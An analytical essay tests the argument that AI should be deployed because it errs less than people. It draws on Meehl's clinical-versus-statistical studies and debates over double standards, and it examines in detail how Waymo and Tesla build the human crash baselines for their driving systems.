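# Comparing AI with flawed human performance to justify deploying it

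## The argument and its four premises

The better-than-human argument is a common defence of giving an AI system a task that people do now. Its proponents concede that the system makes mistakes, but say that people make more of them, or worse ones. Waymo argues this way when it compares its driverless taxis' crashes with those of human drivers, and so do supporters of bail algorithms when they compare the algorithms with judges. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that critics measure AI against "some platonic ideal" when they ought to measure it against current practice, which he thinks is far worse than AI.

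Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People now do the task, and they cause harm at some rate.
2. The AI system causes harm at a lower rate.
3. Each AI decision replaces one human decision, so the number of decisions does not grow.
4. Nothing else that matters gets worse. The harm does not shift onto other people, errors do not start to coincide, and someone still answers for them.

If all four premises hold, deploying the system reduces harm. Public debate tends to focus on the first two, which come with figures, but the conclusion depends just as much on the other two.

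### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in all

In an invented case, a county benefits office employs investigators who check 10,000 claims a year for fraud. They wrongly cut off 4 percent of the families they check, or 400 families. The office then buys an AI system that wrongly cuts off only 2 percent, so premises 1 and 2 hold. But each check now costs almost nothing, so the office stops sampling and runs all 50,000 of its claims through the system. Even if the error rate stays at 2 percent across the larger pool, 1,000 families lose their benefits by mistake.

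Total harm is the rate of harm multiplied by exposure, which is how often the task is done, such as miles driven, claims checked or commands run. A system with half the human error rate reduces total harm only if exposure less than doubles. If the system had a tenth of the human error rate, the office could check up to ten times as many claims without doing more harm than its investigators had.

The office might still have a good case for its purchase. It now looks for fraud in 40,000 claims that nobody checked before, and the fraud it finds may justify 600 more wrongful cut-offs. But that is a different argument, which requires evidence of how much fraud the extra checks find and doesn't depend on the investigators' error rate.

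Inzlicht counts growth in exposure as a point in AI's favour, because there are more decisions to make than people can handle. His example is Canada, where more than 260,000 people sought asylum in 2023 and the government takes about four years to decide a claim. This example is stronger than the benefits office in one respect, because every asylum seeker eventually needs a decision. A faster system mostly brings those decisions forward, whereas most of the 50,000 families didn't need a fraud check.

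### Which humans

Premise 2 is incomplete unless it specifies whose rate the AI system has to beat. There are at least three candidates for this human baseline, the human performance to which the AI system is compared.

The status quo baseline is what people doing the task now achieve, including those who are tired, rushed or biased. In the benefits office, that is the 4 percent error rate of investigators who have perhaps fifteen minutes for each file. The best-practice baseline is what competent people achieve when they are attentive and have proper equipment and enough time. Suppose an investigator with the complete file and an afternoon to phone the family gets 1 percent wrong. The AI system, with its 2 percent error rate, then beats the status quo baseline but falls short of the best-practice one.

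The no-service baseline is what happens when no human would have done the task. It applies to the 40,000 extra claims, which nobody would check without the system. Some fraud would go through, but no family would lose its benefits by mistake. The AI system cannot improve on this baseline for wrongful cut-offs, however accurate it is, because the baseline has none.

In other cases, the no-service baseline is very easy for AI to beat. McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, proposes comparing AI with the "Best Available Human Option", meaning the realistic substitute given the time, money and expertise available. He describes a dispute in his homeowners' association over how to split the cost of repaving a road. A lawyer would have cost about as much as the paving, so he asked an AI system. Few people in his position would have hired the lawyer, so the system's advice only had to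 be better than none. McNeilly does not apply this rule to air safety, nuclear power, certain medical procedures or criminal sentencing, where he wants layers of checks that aim to get as close to perfection as possible.

None of the three is the right baseline in general, because the baseline depends on what would happen if the system were not deployed. If an office must choose between its present staff and the AI system, the status quo is the fair comparison. Often, however, the office could instead spend the money on shortening queues or giving staff better tools, and the comparison should then include best practice, or something nearer to it than today's practice.

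### What an error rate leaves out

The fourth premise is broad. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, Andrew Ng, who builds commercial AI systems for a living, argues that outperforming radiologists on test data does not justify using an X-ray system in a hospital, because administrators also care about safety, bias and performance on rare conditions.

Two systems with the same error rate can distribute their errors very differently. The investigators' 400 mistakes might fall more or less anywhere, while the software's might fall mainly on families with irregular wages. Errors can also be correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases. When one investigator misreads a file, a colleague on the appeals desk has a fair chance of reading it correctly. If software misreads the file and the appeals desk runs the same software, it will probably repeat the mistake. Correlated errors can make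 a second check nearly worthless even when each check looks good by itself. Software can also make it harder to establish who is responsible for a wrong decision. A family can name the investigator who cut it off, but when software makes the decision, the office and the vendor may blame each other.

### Where the argument comes from

The comparison is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on whether trained clinicians or simple formulas better predict such things as college grades, parole violations and recovery from psychosis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's tally of 16 to 20 studies, the number depending on how strictly one admits them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. In one study, a clerk at the University of Minnesota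 predicted the first-term grades of 162 freshmen by putting each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The university's counsellors, most of whom held doctorates, had both numbers plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their forecasts were no better than the clerk's.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarises two later reviews that found the same pattern. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 predictions. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 46 percent, the two came within about five percentage points of each other in 48 percent, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6 percent. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that 52 percent of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods and 10 percent favoured clinicians.

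Meehl worried about the human baseline. He complained that the studies gave too little information about the clinicians' skill, and that only five scored each clinician separately. Some of his readers argued that the formula should be compared with the best clinician rather than the average one, an early version of the choice between best practice and the status quo. Meehl doubted that using the best clinician would change the results much, and noted that it is hard to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

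Measurement was a problem too. In a study of 1,000 Illinois parole cases, two prison psychiatrists could call a case doubtful and set it aside, and the published results do not show how often they did. The formula had to call every case. By Meehl's figures it was right about 69 percent of the men it expected to fail, against 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists, who did slightly better than the formula on the men they expected to succeed. (Recht gives the formula 51 percent on failures and 86 percent on successes, so the direction of the gap depends on which account one uses.)

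Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even a crude formula can outperform experts. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because it is based on only 23 students, but equal weights beat the human judges in all five studies Dawes tabulated. He argued that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it into an overall judgment.

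Critics told Dawes that he had used the wrong judges, and one university vice-president assured him that better ones would do better. Dawes replied that the critics had failed to produce such people in 25 years. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell neurosis from psychosis. Five beat the equal-weights formula, but none beat a formula with properly fitted weights. This reply is strong where the task is only to combine a fixed set of facts, but weaker where the best-practice human would gather more.

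Recht himself thinks the rules of the contest make the formula win almost by definition. Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, gave both sides the same machine-readable data, and scored them on average. Suppose that 30 percent of prisoners with a certain record reoffend, and that the score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). A forecaster who can see only the record minimises the average score by forecasting 0.3 every time, which gives 0.21. Forecasting 0 every time gives 0.30. With other scoring rules, too, the best forecast for a given record depends only on the past rate, which is calculated statistically.

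Human judgment may do better than a formula when the record omits something relevant. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A person would notice the leg. Meehl's answer was to count how often such hunches turn out right, and Recht grants that this is hard to dispute if averages are what matter. But Recht adds that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that aren't included in any score, and that formulas become less accurate as the population changes. So a lower error rate measured at purchase may not last, and it covers only the harms that someone chose to score.

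The economist Harold Demsetz supplied the other half of the argument in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He attacked what he called the nirvana approach, in which an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal, finds a gap and declares the arrangement inefficient. He preferred to compare one real arrangement with another. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) explains that he was worried about economists who spot a market failure and prescribe a government remedy without asking how real legislators and regulators would carry it out. Defenders of AI use the same reasoning against critics who demand perfection, but it applies equally to the defenders. If they compare AI with a tired investigator on a Friday afternoon, they have to judge the AI system as the office will really run it, which a laboratory score does not describe.

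The economist Sendhil Mullainathan introduced bias into this form of the argument in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), which compares two of his own studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months sending fictitious résumés to employers and found that a white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50 percent. The second examined an algorithm that selects patients for extra care and had affected roughly 100 million people in the United States. Its designers had used health spending as a proxy for sickness. Because society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm understated black patients' needs. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who get extra help.

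Finding the second bias took only a statistical exercise, and Mullainathan's team soon had a prototype to correct it. Nobody has a comparable fix for bias in hiring managers. Mullainathan says algorithms can reduce discrimination given "proper regulation", including stored data and trained auditors, "which we do not currently have." This is a reason to expect better algorithms once that regulation exists, but it does not show that the algorithm already running in the hospital was better than the doctors. That algorithm also reached a hundred million patients, so a single bad design choice could affect a great many people.

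### The dispute over double standards

The best-known case against holding AI to a higher standard than people concerns transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object to proposals that would bar AI from important decisions until it can explain its inner workings. A judge gives reasons, but they do not reveal the process in her brain that produced the sentence, and people often invent their reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to the kind of explanation a judge gives, such as which factors counted and how heavily. They think the stakes of the decision should set the standard, whether a person or a machine makes it. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work is reported in Young (2022), think the public holds AI to a higher standard because people mistakenly believe they understand how other humans decide.

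One reason to ask more of machines anyway is that engineers can inspect software in a way that nobody can yet inspect a brain. After Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, investigators needed to know that the Boeing 737 Max's control system relied on a single sensor and that the sensor had failed. It would have helped them little to hear that the system "believed" the nose was too high. Designers also bear more responsibility for an algorithm's results because they choose how it works, which nobody does for a colleague's brain.

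Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people and machines may be equally opaque but denies that this makes them equally safe. He argues that human opacity is old, familiar and much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change fast. He writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an opaque system may be racist in new ways that are harder to detect. This seems the stronger objection, because it bears directly on premise 4. Institutions designed appeals, second signatures and cross-examination to catch the mistakes that people are known to make, so these checks can miss unfamiliar ones.

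Zerilli and colleagues are less convincing on accountability. They answer the complaint that nobody can punish an algorithm by saying that a machine has no bad motives for punishment to correct. But the companies that sell these systems and the agencies that buy them have plenty of motives. Zerilli and colleagues do concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it becomes far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would then be little reason beyond efficiency to adopt a system that was only as good as people.

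People also apply a double standard without any theory behind it. Dawes had seen this at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, which dropped a diagnostic formula because it "made obvious errors", although no clinician had ever matched its performance. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested the reaction in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers forecasting how well business students had done. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made their own forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Each then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own. The model forecast better than people did in all five experiments, but people who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform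 a human.

Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and compare it to a driver who forgives his own bad detour but stops trusting the GPS after it makes one. The finding supports those who complain that AI gets no credit for being better, but it doesn't help them show that a given system is better, because the researchers in these experiments knew from the start that the algorithm was.

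The aversion also doesn't appear everywhere. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes attitudes that vary with the setting, including cases of algorithm appreciation, where people follow advice more readily because it comes from an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point. Both groups rejected correct algorithmic advice at a rate of roughly 45 percent, and accepted wrong advice significantly less often. An office that installs an AI system to advise its staff will have to plan for both errors.

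## Waymo's driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other American cities. Few companies that argue their AI is better than humans have evidence as good as Waymo's. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, it publishes its mileage voluntarily, and outside researchers have used their own methods to repeat the comparison with human drivers. They agree that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers do, but their estimates of the difference vary, mostly because they count the human crashes differently.

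### How Waymo builds its baseline

Waymo can count its own crashes and miles almost exactly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, makes operators of driverless cars report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag goes off, along with many minor bumps. Nobody keeps such a complete record for human drivers. Waymo explains on its safety site how it estimates their crash rate:

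1. It takes police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where its taxis operate. It advises against using a national average, as Tesla does, because crash rates vary so much from place to place.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets and removes freeways from both the crashes and the miles.
3. It counts vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it has to count each human-driven car too. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
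4. It reweights the human rate by location. Dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile, so each area counts in proportion to the miles that Waymo's cars drive there.
5. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them never reach the police.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo taxi at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, just as it would count in the human baseline. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the adjustments don't account for time of day because the human mileage data give only yearly averages. Waymo's cars can also request help from human staff in confusing situations, so the record measures software with occasional human advice.

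### Results through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human baseline of 3.77. That amounts to about 180 injury crashes, compared with just over 1,000 expected at the baseline rate. About three crashes seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected.

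The correction for unreported crashes raises the estimated reduction from about 74 percent to 82. It assumes that police reports miss 32 percent of injury crashes, so without it the human baseline is 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo concedes that the 32 percent is a national estimate, that underreporting may differ between cities, and that the margin of error is hard to estimate. But dropping the correction altogether would be unfair to Waymo, which must report every alleged injury, while human drivers often don't report minor ones. So 74 percent is a lower bound, at least as far as unreported crashes are concerned.

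The human baseline also varies between cities far more than Waymo's record does. Waymo's cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of five cities, while the baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix, even though its cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. The reduction for the San Francisco cars would be 66 percent if they were compared with Phoenix drivers. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected at human baseline rates, so the national result depends heavily on the accuracy of that city's baseline.

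Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who can get hurt, but a robotaxi on its way to a pickup does not. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52 percent of the driverless crashes in federal reports from all operators happened with nobody aboard. Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. When only occupied driverless cars are counted, their share rises to 44 percent, which closes about 42 percent of the gap. Jang's data include no mileage, so they show how harmful the crashes were but not how often they happened per mile.

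Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other cars. Its airbag data are a better answer, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside the car. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 percent rarer, and Waymo does not adjust its counts of these crashes for underreporting.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, Waymo raises the human count to include crashes that the police never heard about, whereas Teoh and colleagues cut the driverless count down to crashes that the police probably would have heard about. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called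 the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure can be ignored because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been almost 50 percent lower than the human rate.

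The 68 percent covers all police-reportable crashes, including those that only dent a car. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 81 percent fewer, almost exactly Waymo's figure. But the two studies reach that result with very different estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco, which can be compared directly after removing the 32 percent correction from Waymo's baselines.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's baseline | Waymo's baseline without the correction | Teoh and colleagues' baseline |
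|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two baselines are nearly the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city of San Francisco. Waymo also reweights its baseline towards the busy streets that its taxis use most. Waymo's choice seems better for deciding what the taxis replace, since a ride across downtown doesn't replace a drive in the suburbs.

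Geography doesn't fully explain the 35 percent, though. Waymo's injury crash rate was still 76 percent lower than that of these same Bay Area drivers. The Bay Area has oddly few minor human crashes on record. Per million miles, Phoenix drivers had about 3.3 police-reported crashes with no recorded injury, Los Angeles drivers 2.3 and Bay Area drivers only 1.1, although Phoenix and the Bay Area have almost the same rate of injury crashes. It is more likely that police records there include fewer of the minor crashes than that Bay Area drivers are unusually good at avoiding them. Streetsblog SF's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also raises the possibility that inconsistent reporting explains the result.

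Both studies rely on mileage data Waymo supplies. Its competitors publish little or none, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Teoh and colleagues warn against assuming that the results apply to other companies or to cities Waymo has not yet entered.

### Deaths

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. In the institute's data, a human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles in that study, average drivers would have had about one fatal crash. Waymo had none, but average drivers would also have had none about one time in three.

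At the same rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A fleet that had none over that distance would almost certainly be safer than average, but a fleet that had two could still have been lucky. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra of the policy research organisation RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Their rate is about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo has nearly covered the required distance, but the calculation applies only if the fleet has had no deaths. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo has driven little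 or not at all.

Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the test includes only the kinds of crash that people already have, so it can't reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

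### Which driver

Both studies use the status quo baseline, which includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or texting. Teoh and colleagues think this comparison is legitimate but distinguish it from asking how well a person could drive. They add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe.

Waymo used to set a stricter standard for its cars. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company wrote that if it only had to beat "drivers at their worst", the safety of its cars "would not be in question". It wanted to measure them against a "nominal safe driver" instead. Its simulations still use such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). But Waymo can't calculate a real-world crash rate for NIEON drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

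To match Waymo, sober, attentive drivers would need to have less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes, since Waymo's injury crash rate of 0.67 is 18 percent of the baseline. Without the correction for underreporting, the figure is about a quarter. These drivers are surely safer than average, but the police data can't show whether they are four or five times safer.

Drivers of new cars are easier to measure, and there is a good reason to measure them. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a "risk subsidy". In its example, a company fits its cars with automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the cars become much safer than average. The company then adds self-driving software that makes them somewhat more dangerous. The cars are still safer than the average human driver, but they would be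 safer with a person driving.

The reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims over about 25 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer, so newer cars explain very little of its advantage.

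Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) analyses a crash in which the judgment of the car's driving depends on which standard is used. On January 23, 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo taxi, suffering only minor injuries. Waymo's defenders said that a human driver would have reacted more slowly and hit the child harder, which is probably true. But it was drop-off time, with double-parked cars and a crossing guard, and a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared.

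The newsletter's author supports driverless cars and has some sympathy for this standard, but thinks it is hard to write down in advance. If regulators decide what counts as careful only after a crash, every crash will look like carelessness, and companies will avoid complicated streets. The author would set firm rules for places where the danger is obvious beforehand, such as school zones and active construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and did, and a bad outcome would not automatically imply fault.

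### Extra miles

Premise 3 of the better-than-human argument, that each AI decision replaces a human one, is only partly true of robotaxis. They drive empty between passengers, and they may attract people who would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it has 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles instead of 0.67, and its advantage over a private car falls from 82 to 64 percent. The advantage shrinks less if the passenger would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, which also drives around empty.

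Waymo plays down the risk from added traffic, saying that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That doesn't follow from its own crash rates. At those rates, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replace before injury crashes increased, but if they replace no human driving, every mile they drive adds some risk. The break-even point depends on how many human miles disappear, which Waymo's crash data don't measure. Teoh and colleagues warn that more traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

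### Why lower total harm may not be enough

The car industry says that an automated system has a positive risk balance if it causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces. The term comes from an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, which stated in 2017 that authorities could not justify licensing automated vehicles without a positive risk balance. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, agree that this condition is necessary but argue that it isn't sufficient.

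One of their reasons is that harm can shift from one group to another. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept it. Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift so far, since injury crashes were 93 percent rarer for pedestrians and 86 percent rarer for cyclists. The institute's study can't confirm the cyclist figure because it includes only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, and the margin of error runs from less than half the human rate to almost four times it.

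Koopman and Widen also point out that the law judges each act separately. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself with 40 years of safe driving. They write that a person who has saved a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to treat a computer driver's mistakes as it would treat a human's, and to hold the manufacturer responsible. Similarly, American regulators already look for unreasonable risk in particular features and can order a recall for one dangerous behaviour, such as rolling through stop signs, whatever the car's overall crash rate.

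A company could also excuse crashes its cars help cause by pointing out that the other driver was at fault. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi fleet that brakes so unpredictably that other cars rear-end it twice as often as usual, and the other driver is always to blame. They therefore want safety figures to include every crash, as Waymo's do. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, but Teoh and colleagues found that other cars rear-ended Waymo's 40 percent less often than they did human-driven cars. There were only 13 such crashes, too few to be sure of a reduction, but a doubling looks very unlikely.

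Waymo itself says on its safety site that the crash comparison isn't meant to establish "what is or is not a reasonable level of safety". To judge that, it prepares a safety case before releasing a new version. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo then uses the crash data as a check after release. The disagreement is therefore more about who should decide that a car is ready than about the 82 percent figure. Anyone can download the crash data and recalculate the rates, but Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough because, as Koopman and Widen note, federal regulators do not approve vehicles before they go on the road.

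Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that people will look at each bad crash and ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, rather than judge by statistics. His example is a 2023 crash in San Francisco involving Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran the pedestrian over, stopped, and then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Koopman lists five mistakes the robotaxi made. An inattentive person might have made several of them, but no reasonable driver would have forgotten that somebody was under the car. Cruise ended its driverless service the same month, even though it had published crash rates far below those of human ride-hail drivers.

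### The freeway restriction in California

Waymo had similar trouble in November 2026, though its cars hit no one. Three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to drive around Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. On November 11 the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

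*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo stressed that the incidents on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in the rest of the country. Until then, it had offered freeway trips in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

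Waymo's crash comparison could not have revealed this risk, because it leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate analysis, and doesn't count a car that drives through a work site without hitting anyone. The people in danger were road workers, one of the groups that Koopman and Widen say should not bear extra risk so that others can be safer. The three cars also show how errors can be correlated in a fleet that shares its software, since one flaw can affect every car at once. A repair can also reach every car at once, although the repairs after May evidently didn't work.

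It is unclear whether the restriction made anyone safer. Some of Waymo's passengers presumably went back to human drivers on the same freeways, and Waymo hasn't published a freeway crash rate to compare with theirs. But the department didn't need that comparison to conclude that cars shouldn't drive into places where people are working.

### How much safety people want, and what waiting costs

A self-driving car that is "safer than the average driver" may not satisfy most drivers, because most think they are better than average. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) surveyed American drivers and found that most did rate themselves above average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were before they would ride in one, buy one or allow it on public roads.

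The survey by Liu, Yang and Xu that Koopman and Widen cite found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that a car would have to be about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. On injury crashes, Waymo is 5.6 times as safe by its own baseline and 3.8 times without the correction for unreported crashes. In the institute's study, it is 3.2 times as safe on all police-reportable crashes. Waymo therefore meets or misses the lower threshold depending on the baseline, and is far below the upper one. Both surveys date from before Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, and people may accept a different level of safety after a few rides than they demand in a questionnaire.

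RAND's Kalra argued against such demands in 2016, saying that more people would die while the public waited for perfect driverless cars. About 30,000 people were dying on American roads each year, mostly because of human error. She thought it sensible to allow driverless cars once they were safer than the average driver and created no new risks. She also considered allowing them slightly earlier, which would cause more crashes at first but might help the cars improve faster and save more lives overall. She admitted that a public backlash could ruin the plan, and that companies held to the average-driver standard might make their cars only as safe as it required.

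Koopman and Widen object that early deployment puts today's road users at risk for the sake of future ones, when nobody knows whether the cars will become as safe as promised. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, after the company's test fleet had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death.

This objection has little force against Waymo's service on city streets, where its cars already crash less than people do. If its rates hold, there would be about 310 more injury crashes for every 100 million miles that people drive there instead of Waymo's cars, or about 190 more without the correction. But those figures don't apply to freeways or to other companies' cars. Changing Lanes also notes that the harm from delay, taken alone, would justify any system that was safer than the average driver, however it behaved around children. Regulators can restrict part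 of a service, as California did when it stopped Waymo's freeway trips but not its trips on surface streets, where its cars have their good record.

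## Tesla's supervised driving against the national crash rate

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Tesla driver-assistance feature that steers, brakes, changes lanes and stops at traffic lights, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it goes wrong. Reuters (2026) traced Tesla's best-known safety claim to July 2025, when its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer". In November the board's chair repeated the claim to shareholders, while Elon Musk, the chief executive, showed them a chart with a slightly lower figure, 85 percent fewer crashes, or about a seventh as many. Musk has since gone back to the tenfold figure, according to Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans*.

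Tesla compares FSD with the crash rate for the whole United States, rather than with local rates as Waymo does. Most of the advantage Tesla reports comes from that national baseline, not from FSD.

### How Tesla calculates the national rate

Tesla's cars report their own crashes automatically. The company counts a "major collision" when an airbag goes off, or another restraint that can fire only once. On its methodology page, Tesla explains how it estimates a matching rate for the average American:

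1. It takes the total miles driven nationwide from the Federal Highway Administration.
2. It divides them by the number of vehicles in a federal estimate of more serious crashes, those in which a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle. This gives the average number of miles between major collisions.
3. The federal data don't separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so it borrows the split from its own customers. It works out how the crash rate of manually driven Teslas on highways compares with their overall rate, and applies the same proportion to the national rate.

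Tesla estimates its "U.S. average" for minor collisions in a similar way, from the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. The average is therefore not based on any count of minor collisions in other makes of car.

Tesla's highway claim combines the apparent advantage of driving a Tesla with that of using FSD. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* makes it possible to separate the two. In Tesla's November 2025 figures, the average American drove 1.5 million highway miles between major collisions. People driving Teslas themselves, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, went 5 million miles, and people using FSD went 8.9 million. FSD therefore looks 5.9 times as safe as the average driver, but Teslas without FSD already look 3.3 times as safe, so FSD looks only 1.8 times as safe as driving a Tesla without it.

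### Airbags and tow trucks

In many crashes, a car is towed even though its airbags didn't deploy. Suppose two cars collide and no airbags deploy in either. One has a broken wheel and is towed, while the other drives away. Both cars count towards Tesla's national rate, but if both were Teslas on FSD, neither would count as a major collision.

The federal data also record airbag deployments, so Tesla could have used the same crash measure on both sides of its comparison. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the federal regulator NHTSA, did this for Reuters, and two other researchers checked his work. Tesla's original figure of ten fell to about three. The original figure covered both FSD and Autopilot, an older and simpler highway system that Tesla removed from the comparison in November 2025.

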